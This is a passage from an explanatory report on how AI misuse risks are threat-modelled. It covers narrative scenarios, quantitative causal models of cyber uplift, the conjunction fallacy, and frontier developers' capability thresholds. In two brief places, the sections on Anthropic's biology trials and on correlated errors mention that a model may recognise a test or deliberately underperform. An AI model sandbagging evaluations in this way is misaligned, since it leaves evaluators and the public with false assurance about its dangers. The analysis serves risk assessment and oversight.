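| Polarity | One agent or several interacting | Single agent |
| Linearity | A direct chain of causes, or feedback and cascades | Linear |
| Reach | Harm mainly to those involved, or to third parties | Internalized |
| Order | A direct effect, or a consequence of other effects | First-order |

Chin then maps one pathway for each risk, from a hazard through an event to a consequence. For cyberattacks, the hazard is a model with offensive abilities, the event is an attack, and the consequences include damage to critical infrastructure. The dimensions help identify safeguards for a whole class of risks, such as identity checks on customers wherever the harm is intentional, while the pathway helps identify safeguards for the particular case, such as stronger defences at the target.

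The dimensions separate misuse well from very different problems, such as the carbon emissions of data centres, but are less useful for telling one kind of attack from another. Chin's entries for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons match those for cyberattacks on every dimension except entity. Some entries are also debatable. "Internalized" means that the harm falls mostly on people directly involved in the activity, which describes an epidemic poorly. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective, that each pathway covers only one scenario, and that the method assigns no probabilities.

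Scenario planning also adds structure, but its practitioners use "scenario" for a whole possible future, not for a single attack. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* describes how planners choose a few uncertain features of the world, give each a set of possible values, and combine them. For example, three arrival times for human-level AI (five years, 20 years or much later) and three levels of difficulty in making it safe (easy, moderately hard or very hard) give nine futures. Planners then ask whether a strategy would prevent a given catastrophe in each. Considering the features together can change the answer. If making AI safe turns out to be easy, people might prefer it to arrive sooner for its benefits, even though a later arrival might seem safer.

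The number of combinations grows quickly as variables are added. Convergence Analysis describes one study with five variables and 486 combinations, and another with 14 variables and 15,116,544 combinations. For the larger study, the researchers used an expert survey and a computational method to reduce the set to four. For its original 2023 scenarios, the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) started with five uncertainties that had two extremes each, which made 32 combinations, according to its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Removing the incoherent ones left 13, and experts voted for the final five.

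These futures can serve as settings for a threat model. In the updated set's "Slow Burn" future, AI progress slows and security measures contain most harms, so the furniture maker might stop the email. In "Open Frontier", security measures struggle and open models are widespread, so the criminals might not need an account that a developer could close.

### What stories are good for

Writing a story forces the author to decide what happens next, which can expose an assumption that a general argument would hide. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example from the group's own work. While writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, the group realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, much of which did not exist. They added a programme to develop it earlier in the scenario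 and changed their policy priorities.

Stories can also include facts that are hard to fit into a calculation. In the European exercises, the government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. That could delay the response and let the attacks continue, but an analyst estimating only the attackers' chance of success would have no reason to record it.

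People outside the field can check a story too, without knowing how a language model works. An accounts clerk could say whether a colleague would open the supplier's email, and a factory manager would know whether the company could take orders on paper for a week. GO-Science intends its scenarios for both specialist and non-specialist policymakers, and its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, on the earlier set, includes the results of a public engagement exercise. Developers can also use a story as a test case. The Frontier Model Forum suggests checking whether a model's safeguards would work against the specific attack the story describes.

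### Why detail is misleading

Each detail that has to be true makes a story less likely. Suppose it is certain that a criminal group will attack the furniture maker. The author then adds five details: the email imitates a supplier, a clerk opens it, the group finds the backups, it strikes at a weekend, and the company pays. If each is 80 percent likely and independent of the others, the probability of the whole story is

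$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

Yet the details are what make the story convincing.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this kind of error the conjunction fallacy. The probability that two events both happen can't exceed the probability of either one, so $P(A \text{ and } B) \leq P(A)$, but people often judge otherwise. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14 percent for the suspension and 0.47 percent for both events.

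Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is assuming its cause has happened. An invasion would make a break in relations quite likely, and that impression raises people's estimate that both will happen, even though the invasion is improbable.

Adding a motive has a similar effect, and threat models nearly always include one. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to rank possible findings of a police investigation into a fictional businessman. One group ranked "killed one of his employees" as less likely than another group ranked the same killing with a motive added, to stop the employee from talking to the police. The motive excludes killings for any other reason, so it can only lower the probability. KILL-9's rural compound works in the same way. It removes an objection by explaining why people would release a virus that might kill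 them, but requiring the group to have such a compound makes the scenario less likely.

A story can also make people underestimate a danger. Tversky and Kahneman observe that when people judge by scenarios, an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps seems more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. The furniture maker could lose its files through a phishing email, a stolen password, an old software flaw or an angry employee. Someone who has read only the story above may overestimate the risk from the email and underestimate the total risk.

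### A few stories out of hundreds

Narrative scenarios are more likely to mislead a developer that treats a handful of them as a full account of the risk. Murray and colleagues count 560 combinations of actor, target and type of attack for cyber risks alone. Their companion paper contains nine risk models, equal to less than 2 percent of that number. The percentage exaggerates the gap, because many combinations are unrealistic (amateurs rarely attack well-guarded military targets) and a few common ones may account for much of the harm. Murray and colleagues discard the unrealistic combinations and choose among the rest using historical data and how AI could help, and they include some novel attacks for variety. A developer that chooses scenarios because they are frightening has no such reason to think they represent the rest.

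Advocates of scenarios accept much of this criticism. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a detailed story can seem more likely than it is, and that readers can't tell which details matter or how confident the author is in them. It recommends writing several scenarios with different starting points, asking outsiders to review them, and adding notes. In the furniture story, the author could note that the day of the attack doesn't matter, but that the analysis would change if the model were available only to vetted users.

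GO-Science describes its scenarios as tools, "not predictions", and gives no likelihoods. This avoids made-up numbers, but readers will still form an impression of which futures are likely. Officials with a limited budget also have to choose which futures to prepare for. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that scenarios without estimates can't support such trade-offs.

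In *Multiple scenario development*, Schoemaker (1993) defends scenario planning by suggesting that it uses one bias to correct another. People tend to be too sure of their expectations, and a vivid story can make them take a different future seriously. This is a reason to write several stories, since a single one may replace one narrow expectation with another. The evidence that scenario planning works is mixed. In three field studies of long-range decisions about US transport infrastructure, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) found that using several scenarios did not shift experts' judgments consistently in either direction.

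Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way to judge probability. An analyst can follow that advice by using the story to find the steps of an attack, then estimating the likelihood of each step separately and accounting for the other routes to the same harm.

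## Threat models written as quantitative causal models

A quantitative causal model describes the same chain of events as a story would, but assigns a number to each link. The analyst estimates each factor in expected harm, first without AI and then with it, and compares the total expected harm in the two cases.

### A worked example

In this invented case, criminal groups extort companies in three steps: they break in, reach the backups and encrypt the files.

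| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 100 | 120 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 | × 1.5 |
| Chance of breaking in | 0.5 | 0.6 | × 1.2 |
| Chance of then reaching the backups | 0.4 | 0.5 | × 1.25 |
| Chance of then encrypting the files | 0.5 | 0.5 | × 1 |
| Successes per year | 100 | 270 | × 2.7 |
| Harm per success | $2 million | $2 million | × 1 |
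| Expected harm per year | $200 million | $540 million | × 2.7 |

The number of attempts rises from 1,000 to 1,800, a factor of 1.8, and the chance that an attempt succeeds rises from 10 to 15 percent, a factor of 1.5. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calls the first effect "volume uplift" and the second "efficacy uplift". An evaluator who measured only the chance of success would predict that harm rises by $100 million, to $300 million. The true increase is $340 million, so the test would miss about 70 percent of the added harm.

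The model also helps compare safeguards. If a developer's monitoring brought the groups back to ten attempts a year, expected harm would fall from $540 million to $360 million. If a filter removed AI's help with breaking in, harm would fall only to $450 million.

### The six steps

Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, build such models in six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios.
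2. Break each one into quantities that somebody can estimate.
3. Estimate each quantity for a world without AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change at different scores.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

Each of the 560 possible cyber scenarios combines one of RAND's five levels of attacker, a critical infrastructure sector from official lists, and one of the seven types of attack that Rodriguez and colleagues used. The analysts infer intent from the actor and the method, so it has no separate list. The nine scenarios in the companion study range from an amateur who redirects a company's invoice payments to a leading state that steals missile designs. Within each of two pairs of scenarios, the main difference is the size of the victim, which lets the analysts test whether AI helps attackers reach larger,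 better-defended targets.

The analysts split the chance of success into steps, following their rules on how far to break it down. They draw the result as a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each cause to the quantities it affects. For example, an arrow runs from a benchmark score to the chance of breaking in.

As a baseline for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, the companion study estimates that ten groups of the relevant kind each make 200 attempts a year, that 6.4 percent succeed, and that each success costs about $0.8 million, for a total of $102 million a year. The analysts checked whether these figures were plausible. They imply ransom income of about $210,000 per gang member before costs. Scaled up to the whole ransomware trade, they imply about $600 million a year in ransoms, not far from the $813 million that the analysis company Chainalysis reported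 for 2024.

An outside specialist also reviews each baseline. To test this safeguard, Murray and colleagues sent one reviewer 12 probabilities, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. This suggests that the review can catch large errors, but the test involved only one person and doesn't show that he would notice a moderately wrong figure.

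The method relies on benchmarks as indicators because anyone can run them cheaply on each new model. Trials with human volunteers give fuller evidence, but they are expensive and their results apply to models that soon go out of date. Reports of real incidents involving AI are still too scarce to rely on. A suitable benchmark has tasks that resemble the attack step and is hard enough that the best models still score well below the maximum. The analysts rank its tasks by difficulty and pick about five to mark levels of ability.

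The experts then answer questions such as how likely a crime group with full access to an AI model is to get into the network, if a given task is the hardest the model can reliably solve. "Reliably" means more than nine times in ten. The experts follow the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. The group discusses the answers, each expert revises their own in private, and the analysts combine the revised answers.

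The discussion can reveal obstacles that a benchmark would not. In the ransomware study, one expert pointed out that the hardest part of entering the trade isn't technical. Many gangs rent their software from a larger operation, and one such operation, LockBit, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, a barrier that AI doesn't remove. Other experts replied that newcomers could use old, freely available ransomware code, although victims may be less willing to pay a gang with no reputation.

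A Monte Carlo simulation picks a value for each quantity from the range the experts gave, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many thousands of times. Murray and colleagues take all the values in one round from the same expert, so that the expert's optimism or pessimism affects every value in that round.

Suppose the experts in the worked example are 90 percent sure that each of four quantities (groups, attempts, chance of success and harm per success) lies between half and double its best guess. If their errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low by any given multiple, the 90 percent range for expected harm runs from $135 million to about $2.2 billion. The average is about $770 million, higher than the $540 million from multiplying the best guesses, because the range extends much further above $540 million than below it. The chance that expected harm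 exceeds $1 billion is about 23 percent.

That 23 percent reflects uncertainty about the average year but not luck in any particular year, which the simulation by Murray and colleagues also leaves out. The omission makes little difference when there are 270 successes a year, because good and bad luck largely cancel out. It matters a great deal for a rare catastrophe, because the average is then a poor guide to any one year. An official who needs to know the chance of a disastrous year would also need to simulate the attacks themselves.

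### What the nine cyber models estimated

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* compared a world without AI with one in which attackers had full access to the best models of late 2025. Expected harm was higher with AI in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was in phishing by amateurs, where AI could already research victims and write personalised emails. The estimates rose again for a hypothetical AI model that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

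In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state, AI appeared to reduce the harm. The paper gives two explanations. AI tools of the time might have misled skilled operators or slowed them down, and some of the apparent reduction may come from a flaw in the estimates. Simulated experts, AI models playing the part of human ones, often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Narrowing a range that stretches far upwards lowers its average, even if the best guess stays the same. In the worked example, removing the uncertainty would cut the average from $770 million to $540 million without any change in what the criminals could do.

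No single factor explained the increases across the nine scenarios. The paper calculates each factor's share of an increase using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. In the worked example, this method would attribute 18 percent of the rise to the number of groups, 41 percent to attempts per group and 41 percent to the chance of success. In the real models, attempts per actor was never the largest factor at either level of AI. The simulated experts cited fear of the police and a lack of infrastructure as reasons criminals would not attack much more often.

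According to the paper's summary, AI helped most with three attack stages, which were getting in, running malicious code, and the final encryption or disruption. The detailed results add moving between machines and gaining higher privileges. Getting in was among the most important stages in many scenarios, but its estimated chance of success fell in some. The paired scenarios gave no clear sign that AI would shift ransomware gangs to larger companies. The number of attackers targeting large power utilities rose relative to the number targeting small ones, but successful attacks on large ones rose by less.

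#### Human and simulated experts

Nine human experts provided estimates for only one model, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. To cover all the models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. For the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of actors, were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

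The uplift estimates for the other eight scenarios therefore depend on simulated experts who agreed with human experts about probabilities but not about quantities. If the human experts were right, those estimates are probably too low. But the human experts may have been wrong, and there is no record of actual outcomes to check against. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated less harm from a more capable AI model than from a weaker one, which makes little sense when the stronger model can do everything the weaker one can.

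The simulated experts gave very wide ranges, and the human experts were even less certain. For the same ransomware scenario with 2025 AI, the simulated experts' 90 percent range for annual harm was $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, a 200-fold difference. Their range for the chance of a successful attack was 0.4 to 15 percent.

### A figure for cyber but not for biology

Anterola and colleagues use the same basic factors, but they chose most of the values themselves, without a panel of experts, and report single figures without a simulation. This makes their calculation quick to follow and easy to challenge. They estimate that public access to Claude Mythos Preview would add $68 billion a year to cyber losses, which is the sum of ten calculations, one for each type of attack. For ransomware against large enterprises, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI. They assume that access to Mythos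 Preview would add 10 percent, or 5,000 attempts, and that 60 percent of these would succeed at a cost of $4 million each, which comes to $12 billion in added harm.

The 60 percent figure comes from ten attempts at the 32-step simulated attack, six of which the model completed. With so few attempts, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent, even in the simulation. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps, and got 8.4 percent. They describe the gap between the two estimates as an open question. Using 8.4 percent for both types of attack on large enterprises would reduce the $68 billion total to about $52 billion.

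Another assumption lowers the estimate. The calculation counts only the additional attempts and assumes that existing attackers do not improve. Without AI, half of their 50,000 attempts succeed. If they used the model too and also succeeded 60 percent of the time, the added harm from this type of attack would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion. The total is therefore useful as a rough indication that public access to such a model could do billions of dollars of damage, but not as a measurement. Anterola and colleagues propose stronger safeguards once there is evidence that a model can complete the whole simulated attack under fixed conditions. They do not base this trigger on the total, and they say it would stand even if the dollar figures changed.

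They decline to give any figure for biological attacks. Breach reports can correct a bad estimate of cyber harm, but there is almost no modern record of how often people attempt sophisticated biological attacks, how often they succeed, or how many people die. Experts can estimate each stage, but no one can check their estimates against outcomes.

The evidence on AI's contribution is also thin. Anterola and colleagues could not find a biological test that covers every stage of an attack, has support across the field, and is still difficult for the best models. The nearest equivalent is a series of trials by Anthropic. People writing laboratory protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. Anthropic had set a ratio of 2 in advance as a warning sign. Testers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were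 small, so the differences may be due to chance, and a model that recognises a test may perform below its ability.

#### Conditional estimates and probability bands

As Murray and colleagues describe them, Righetti and Halstead's estimates of the risk of a terrorist epidemic avoid part of this problem because they are conditional on a hypothetical rise in the number of undergraduates able to make a virus. Two people who disagree about whether AI has caused such a rise can still agree on how it would affect the risk, and can apply the estimate if a trial later finds that effect. The estimates still depend on a guess about how many people intend to cause an epidemic.

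Another response to thin evidence is to give up exact numbers. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto and colleagues place likelihood and severity in broad bands that span orders of magnitude, and combine them in a matrix with ten levels of risk. Murray and colleagues quote their suggested formula for likelihood:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

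If the three values are 0.9, 0.01 and 0.1, the chance of harm is 0.0009, or a little under one in a thousand. An assessor would report only the band that contains that number.

Experts can agree on a band more easily than on a single number, and a band avoids false precision. But a band can also hide the effect under study. If one band ran from $100 million to $1 billion, both totals in the worked example would fall inside it, and the 2.7-fold rise due to AI would not show. Bands are more useful for a first comparison of very different dangers than for deciding whether one new model makes a known danger worse.

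### Objections to the numbers

#### The parts affect each other

Making each step's probability conditional on the steps before it accounts for only some of the dependencies in a model. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models ignore the link between the chance of success and the number of actors, although an easier crime should attract more criminals. If the higher success rate in the worked example attracted another 60 groups, and they did as well as the rest, expected harm would be $810 million instead of $540 million.

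Errors can also share a cause. If testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperforms, every estimate based on its scores will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility would be the largest source of uncertainty if their models included it. When all four errors in the worked example move together, the 90 percent range widens to between $34 million and $8.6 billion.

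A Bayesian network can represent shared causes, and Murray and colleagues left most of them out to keep the first models manageable. That is a fair defence of the method, but each added connection gives the experts more to estimate. Because the published models omit most shared causes, their ranges are probably too narrow.

#### The numbers look more certain than they are

People can easily mistake a figure such as $102 million for a measurement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* argues for publishing such figures because they let experts find exactly where they disagree. Almost any outcome would seem to fit a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime. If analysts instead predicted that losses would rise tenfold and they didn't, the analysts would know to look for the mistake.

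Murray and colleagues cite aviation, where American regulators require certain catastrophic failures to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The example shows that numerical limits can work, but aircraft engineers can test parts and study decades of accidents. Cybercrime has some comparable data and bioterrorism has almost none, so the case for precise figures is much weaker in those fields.

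#### The inputs are guesses

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. One apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure for AI-assisted attacks that was a third of it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The experts' confidence was also a poor guide, because some of those whose answers were far from the group's average widened their ranges to reflect this, but others hardly did.

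A structured protocol reduces such problems but doesn't remove them. A stronger defense of the quantitative method is that the alternatives also depend on judgment. A company that sets a capability threshold has to guess how much harm the capability would cause, and it usually doesn't publish the guess. The quantitative method at least makes each guess visible, so others can dispute it.

Some of the guesses will also become testable. One model predicts that once AI can solve every BountyBench task, each ransomware group will carry out many more attacks that combine encryption with a threat to publish stolen data. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice. It would be hard to prove that AI caused the rise, since both AI and crime change quickly, but seeing no rise would count against the model.

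#### Benchmarks are poor stand-ins for attacks

In the best BountyBench result available to the researchers, the AI solved five tasks, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 from easiest to hardest. Their method needs a single level of ability, so it treated the AI as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The AI had actually solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks.

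Some benchmarks have little to do with the step they represent. The study used Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, to estimate success in ransom negotiations because neither of its two benchmarks tested bargaining. Several of the human experts doubted that hacking skill is strong evidence of persuasion skill. Cybench also became too easy, and Anterola and colleagues excluded it in July 2026 because top scores had reached about 93 percent. Analysts can replace an old benchmark and keep the rest of the model, but experts then have to estimate what the new scores mean.

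### Stories and calculations compared

| | Narrative scenario | Quantitative causal model |
|---|---|---|
| What it shows | How one attack could unfold and how people might respond | How much harm one kind of attack does in total, and which quantities AI changes |
| What it costs | An author's time, and reviewers who know the setting | Baseline data, a suitable test, and up to a month of part-time work from each expert |
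| What it hides | Failed attempts, other routes, and the odds | Politics, unusual motives, and partial successes |
| How it misleads | Vivid details make it seem likely | Exact figures make it seem certain |

The attack on the furniture maker would be one of the 270 successes in the worked example, though the calculation does not include the clerk who opened the attachment. A developer cannot tell from the story whether limiting the number of attempts would prevent more harm than making break-ins harder.

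Every quantitative model also begins as a story, because somebody has to think of the steps before anyone can estimate them, and anything missing from the story is missing from the model. Engineers often add a "leak" term to a Bayesian network to allow for causes they haven't thought of, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. They also acknowledge that their choice of scenarios favours attacks that were common in the past. They consider this reasonable for a 12-month forecast, but it would be harder to justify over five years.

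Calculation is weakest for an attack that has never happened. The companion study gives the example of amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. Because the baseline number of attempts is zero, experts can't express AI's effect as a percentage increase and have to estimate the number of attacks directly. A story is a better starting point because it can at least show what the amateurs would have to do and which of those steps others have already managed.

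## How AI developers state their threat models

AI developers mostly publish their threat models as capability thresholds, each a sentence or two long, rather than as stories or calculations. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI. Each threshold is a short threat model, so a reader can check it field by field to see what the company has left unspecified.

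### Ability, uplift or outcome

Some thresholds describe what the model can do. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model can reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and writing working attacks on them without human help.

Other thresholds describe how much the model improves an actor's chances. To reach OpenAI's "High" level in biology and chemistry, a model must give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with what they could do with 2021 tools.

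A threshold can also describe the resulting harm. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold combines uplift and harm. In its 2025 framework, Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes, works back to the scenarios that could produce them, and assesses whether a model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. Read literally, "uniquely" could let two companies with equally dangerous models both stay below the threshold, because neither model would be the only one able to help.

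How a developer words a threshold affects how much evidence it needs. It can test an ability by giving the model a task. To measure uplift, it also needs human participants or a good estimate of what people could do without the model. To show that a model adds expected harm, it needs estimates of the other factors in the formula as well. Outcome thresholds are closest to what the public cares about, but outsiders can hardly check them unless the company publishes its estimates. Ability thresholds are easier to check, but they may miss a modest ability that thousands of criminals would use.

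### Anthropic: known and novel weapons

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on July 8, 2026. It has four thresholds: production of known chemical or biological weapons, production of novel ones, AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and automated research. For each, Anthropic gives its own plans and a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry. It doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

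The threshold for known weapons applies to a model that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. The weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". This wording makes the actor and the pathway fairly clear, but it includes no baseline and no figure for severity.

Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. The earlier wording appears in its February 2026 Risk Report, the first in a series on the dangers of its models.

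| Field | Wording of February 2026 | Wording since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Threat actors, for example moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| Steps | Make or obtain the weapon, and deploy it | The whole project, from design to deployment |
| AI's contribution | "Significantly help" | Replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom the team would otherwise have to recruit |
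| Baseline | None | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Severity | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |

The new version is much more specific. Its lower severity floor brings more weapons within its scope, but its entry for AI's contribution excludes some models that the old wording would have covered. For example, if a model let an expert team work three times as fast but the team still had to recruit the specialist, the model would "significantly help" without replacing anyone.

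Anthropic explained that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August 2026 report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers scarce expertise a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that path. He also expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold, or find a way around it, whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, about two weeks after the change. It treated the model as able to help with known weapons but judged that it did not cross the threshold for novel ones. The timing shows why outsiders would want a company to settle its wording well before applying it, though it doesn't show that Anthropic changed the wording for this model's sake.

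Once a model crosses the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying specific pathways and tell policymakers about them. But assessors must already have at least a rough list of those pathways to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

#### The missing cyber threshold

None of the four thresholds covers cyberattacks by human criminals or states. The October 2024 version of the policy had no finished threshold for them either. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on that version, notes that the policy said only that cyber capabilities "require significant investigation". However, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California's law, sorts models into tiers for cyber offence as well as for weapons.

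The omission partly follows from the main policy's definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Most cyberattacks are far less severe. In its February report Anthropic also argues that people can build defences against cyberattacks in a way that they can't against pathogens. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but thinks the company needs to deal with them in practice. Recent events give his view some support. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

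### OpenAI: five criteria and two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks a capability and sets thresholds for it only if it meets five criteria. OpenAI must be able to identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm and to measure the relevant abilities. The harm must also be severe, "net new", and either rapid or irreversible.

The first criterion sensibly makes a threat model a condition of tracking. The second is harder to defend, since the lack of a test doesn't make a danger smaller. OpenAI addresses this with a second list, "Research Categories", for capabilities that need more threat modelling before anyone can measure them rigorously, or that mainly matter because they could weaken safeguards. The list includes nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside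 a classified setting, because much of the necessary information is classified. Anthropic has set these weapons aside because lack of access to materials holds attackers back more than lack of knowledge does. It is working with the US Department of Energy to check that it has modelled the nuclear risk adequately.

OpenAI tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two levels for each category. A model at the "High" level significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. The "Critical" level is for a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. At this level, OpenAI requires safeguards even during development and says it will halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

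In biology and chemistry, moving from "High" to "Critical" changes several fields of the threat model at once. At "High", a novice creates a known threat. At "Critical", an expert develops a highly dangerous new one, or the model, connected to laboratory equipment, completes the whole engineering process itself. A test of how much the model helps people could miss this last case because no human is involved.

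OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations under California's law and the European Code of Practice. It sorts models into three tiers, and Tiers 2 and 3 for weapons and cyberattacks repeat the "High" and "Critical" wording of the *Preparedness Framework* almost exactly. For cyberattacks, Tier 2 adds an actor by specifying "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", whereas the *Preparedness Framework* names no actor for its "High" threshold.

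The two documents set very different minimum levels of severity, because the second adopts the much lower one in California's law. Yet their capability thresholds are almost the same, which suggests that OpenAI didn't derive them from either minimum. A model that can help a novice kill thousands of people can presumably also help a novice kill 50, so the thresholds still cover the most dangerous models. But a weaker model might enable the smaller attack without reaching Tier 2.

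The baseline for the weapons tiers also changes between Tier 1 and Tier 2. A model belongs in Tier 1 if it offers minimal advantage over public information or search engines, and in Tier 2 if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. Search engines now include AI summaries, so a model could fit both descriptions if it were little better than today's search but far better than anything available in 2021.

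### Which fields the thresholds fill

"Open" in this table means that the threshold itself does not specify the field.

| Threshold | Actor | Steps | Baseline | Severity | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background | Make or obtain, then deploy | Open | "Catastrophic damages" | A human uses the model |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Design to deployment | Best AI models of 2023 | COVID-19 or worse | A human team uses the model |
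| OpenAI "High", biology and chemistry | Novices with a basic technical background | Create a known threat | Tools of 2021 | Company-wide floor | A human uses the model |
| OpenAI "Critical", biology and chemistry | An expert, or no human | Develop a new threat, or complete the engineering of a known or new one | Open | For a new threat, comparable to the most dangerous class of pathogens | One version needs no human |
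| OpenAI "High", cyber | Open | A whole operation, or finding and exploiting flaws | "Existing bottlenecks", undated | Company-wide floor | The model automates the work |
| OpenAI "Critical", cyber | Open | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws, or a whole new form of attack | Open | Company-wide floor | No human, or only one who sets the goal |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Open | Open | "Additional" harm, undated | "Severe scale" | Open |

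Unlike most of the weapons thresholds, the cyber thresholds here don't name the actor. This may be partly because a person's skill matters less when a model can run an attack by itself. But the person's goal still matters, since a fully automated attack does different damage depending on whether the person who starts it wants a ransom or a blackout. Amazon's and Microsoft's cyber policies are more informative because both describe a human attacker.

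None of the seven thresholds specifies how many such actors exist or how often they would try. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm, which can't be calculated without those numbers, so its assessors have to supply them.

### One model, different verdicts

The thresholds use different baselines, or none, so the same model can cross one company's threshold but not another's. For example, a new model might triple novices' success at a laboratory plan compared with the tools of 2021, but raise it by only a tenth compared with the best free AI model.

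OpenAI's wording requires the first comparison, so the new model would probably reach the "High" level. In a threshold worded like Google DeepMind's, "additional expected harm" could mean harm beyond what the free model already enables, and then the new model might not reach the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons specifies no baseline, so two assessors could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model had crossed it.

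Anthropic's February report fills part of this gap by describing the danger as help that goes well beyond what is on the public internet. In the trial it cites, the comparison group could use the internet but not Anthropic's models. It is unclear from this description whether the group could use another company's models.

The thresholds for automated research have the same problem. Anthropic's applies if AI could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress and seems likely to speed it up further. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one, so if the effective computing power behind AI normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold. OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement applies if a model does the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if it delivers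 a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that the same progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. A company whose AI tripled the pace of progress could meet Anthropic's speed threshold without meeting OpenAI's.

Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February and says it "has proven difficult to operationalize". One difficulty was again the choice of baseline. AI could do more and more of the research while other sources of progress run out, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Progress would then be no faster than in the past, but much faster than it would be without AI tools. Anthropic decided that this case would not cross the threshold, because a steady trend gives little reason to expect a sudden acceleration. That fits its worry about AI that improves itself faster and faster, but it is less reassuring to someone worried about how much of the research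 humans still understand.

These differences limit what anyone can learn from a company's announcement. If one developer reports that its model has reached a threshold and another reports that its own has not, the first model isn't necessarily more dangerous, since its developer may just have chosen an older baseline. A malicious user can pick whichever capable model has the weaker safeguards.

### How a Risk Report argues

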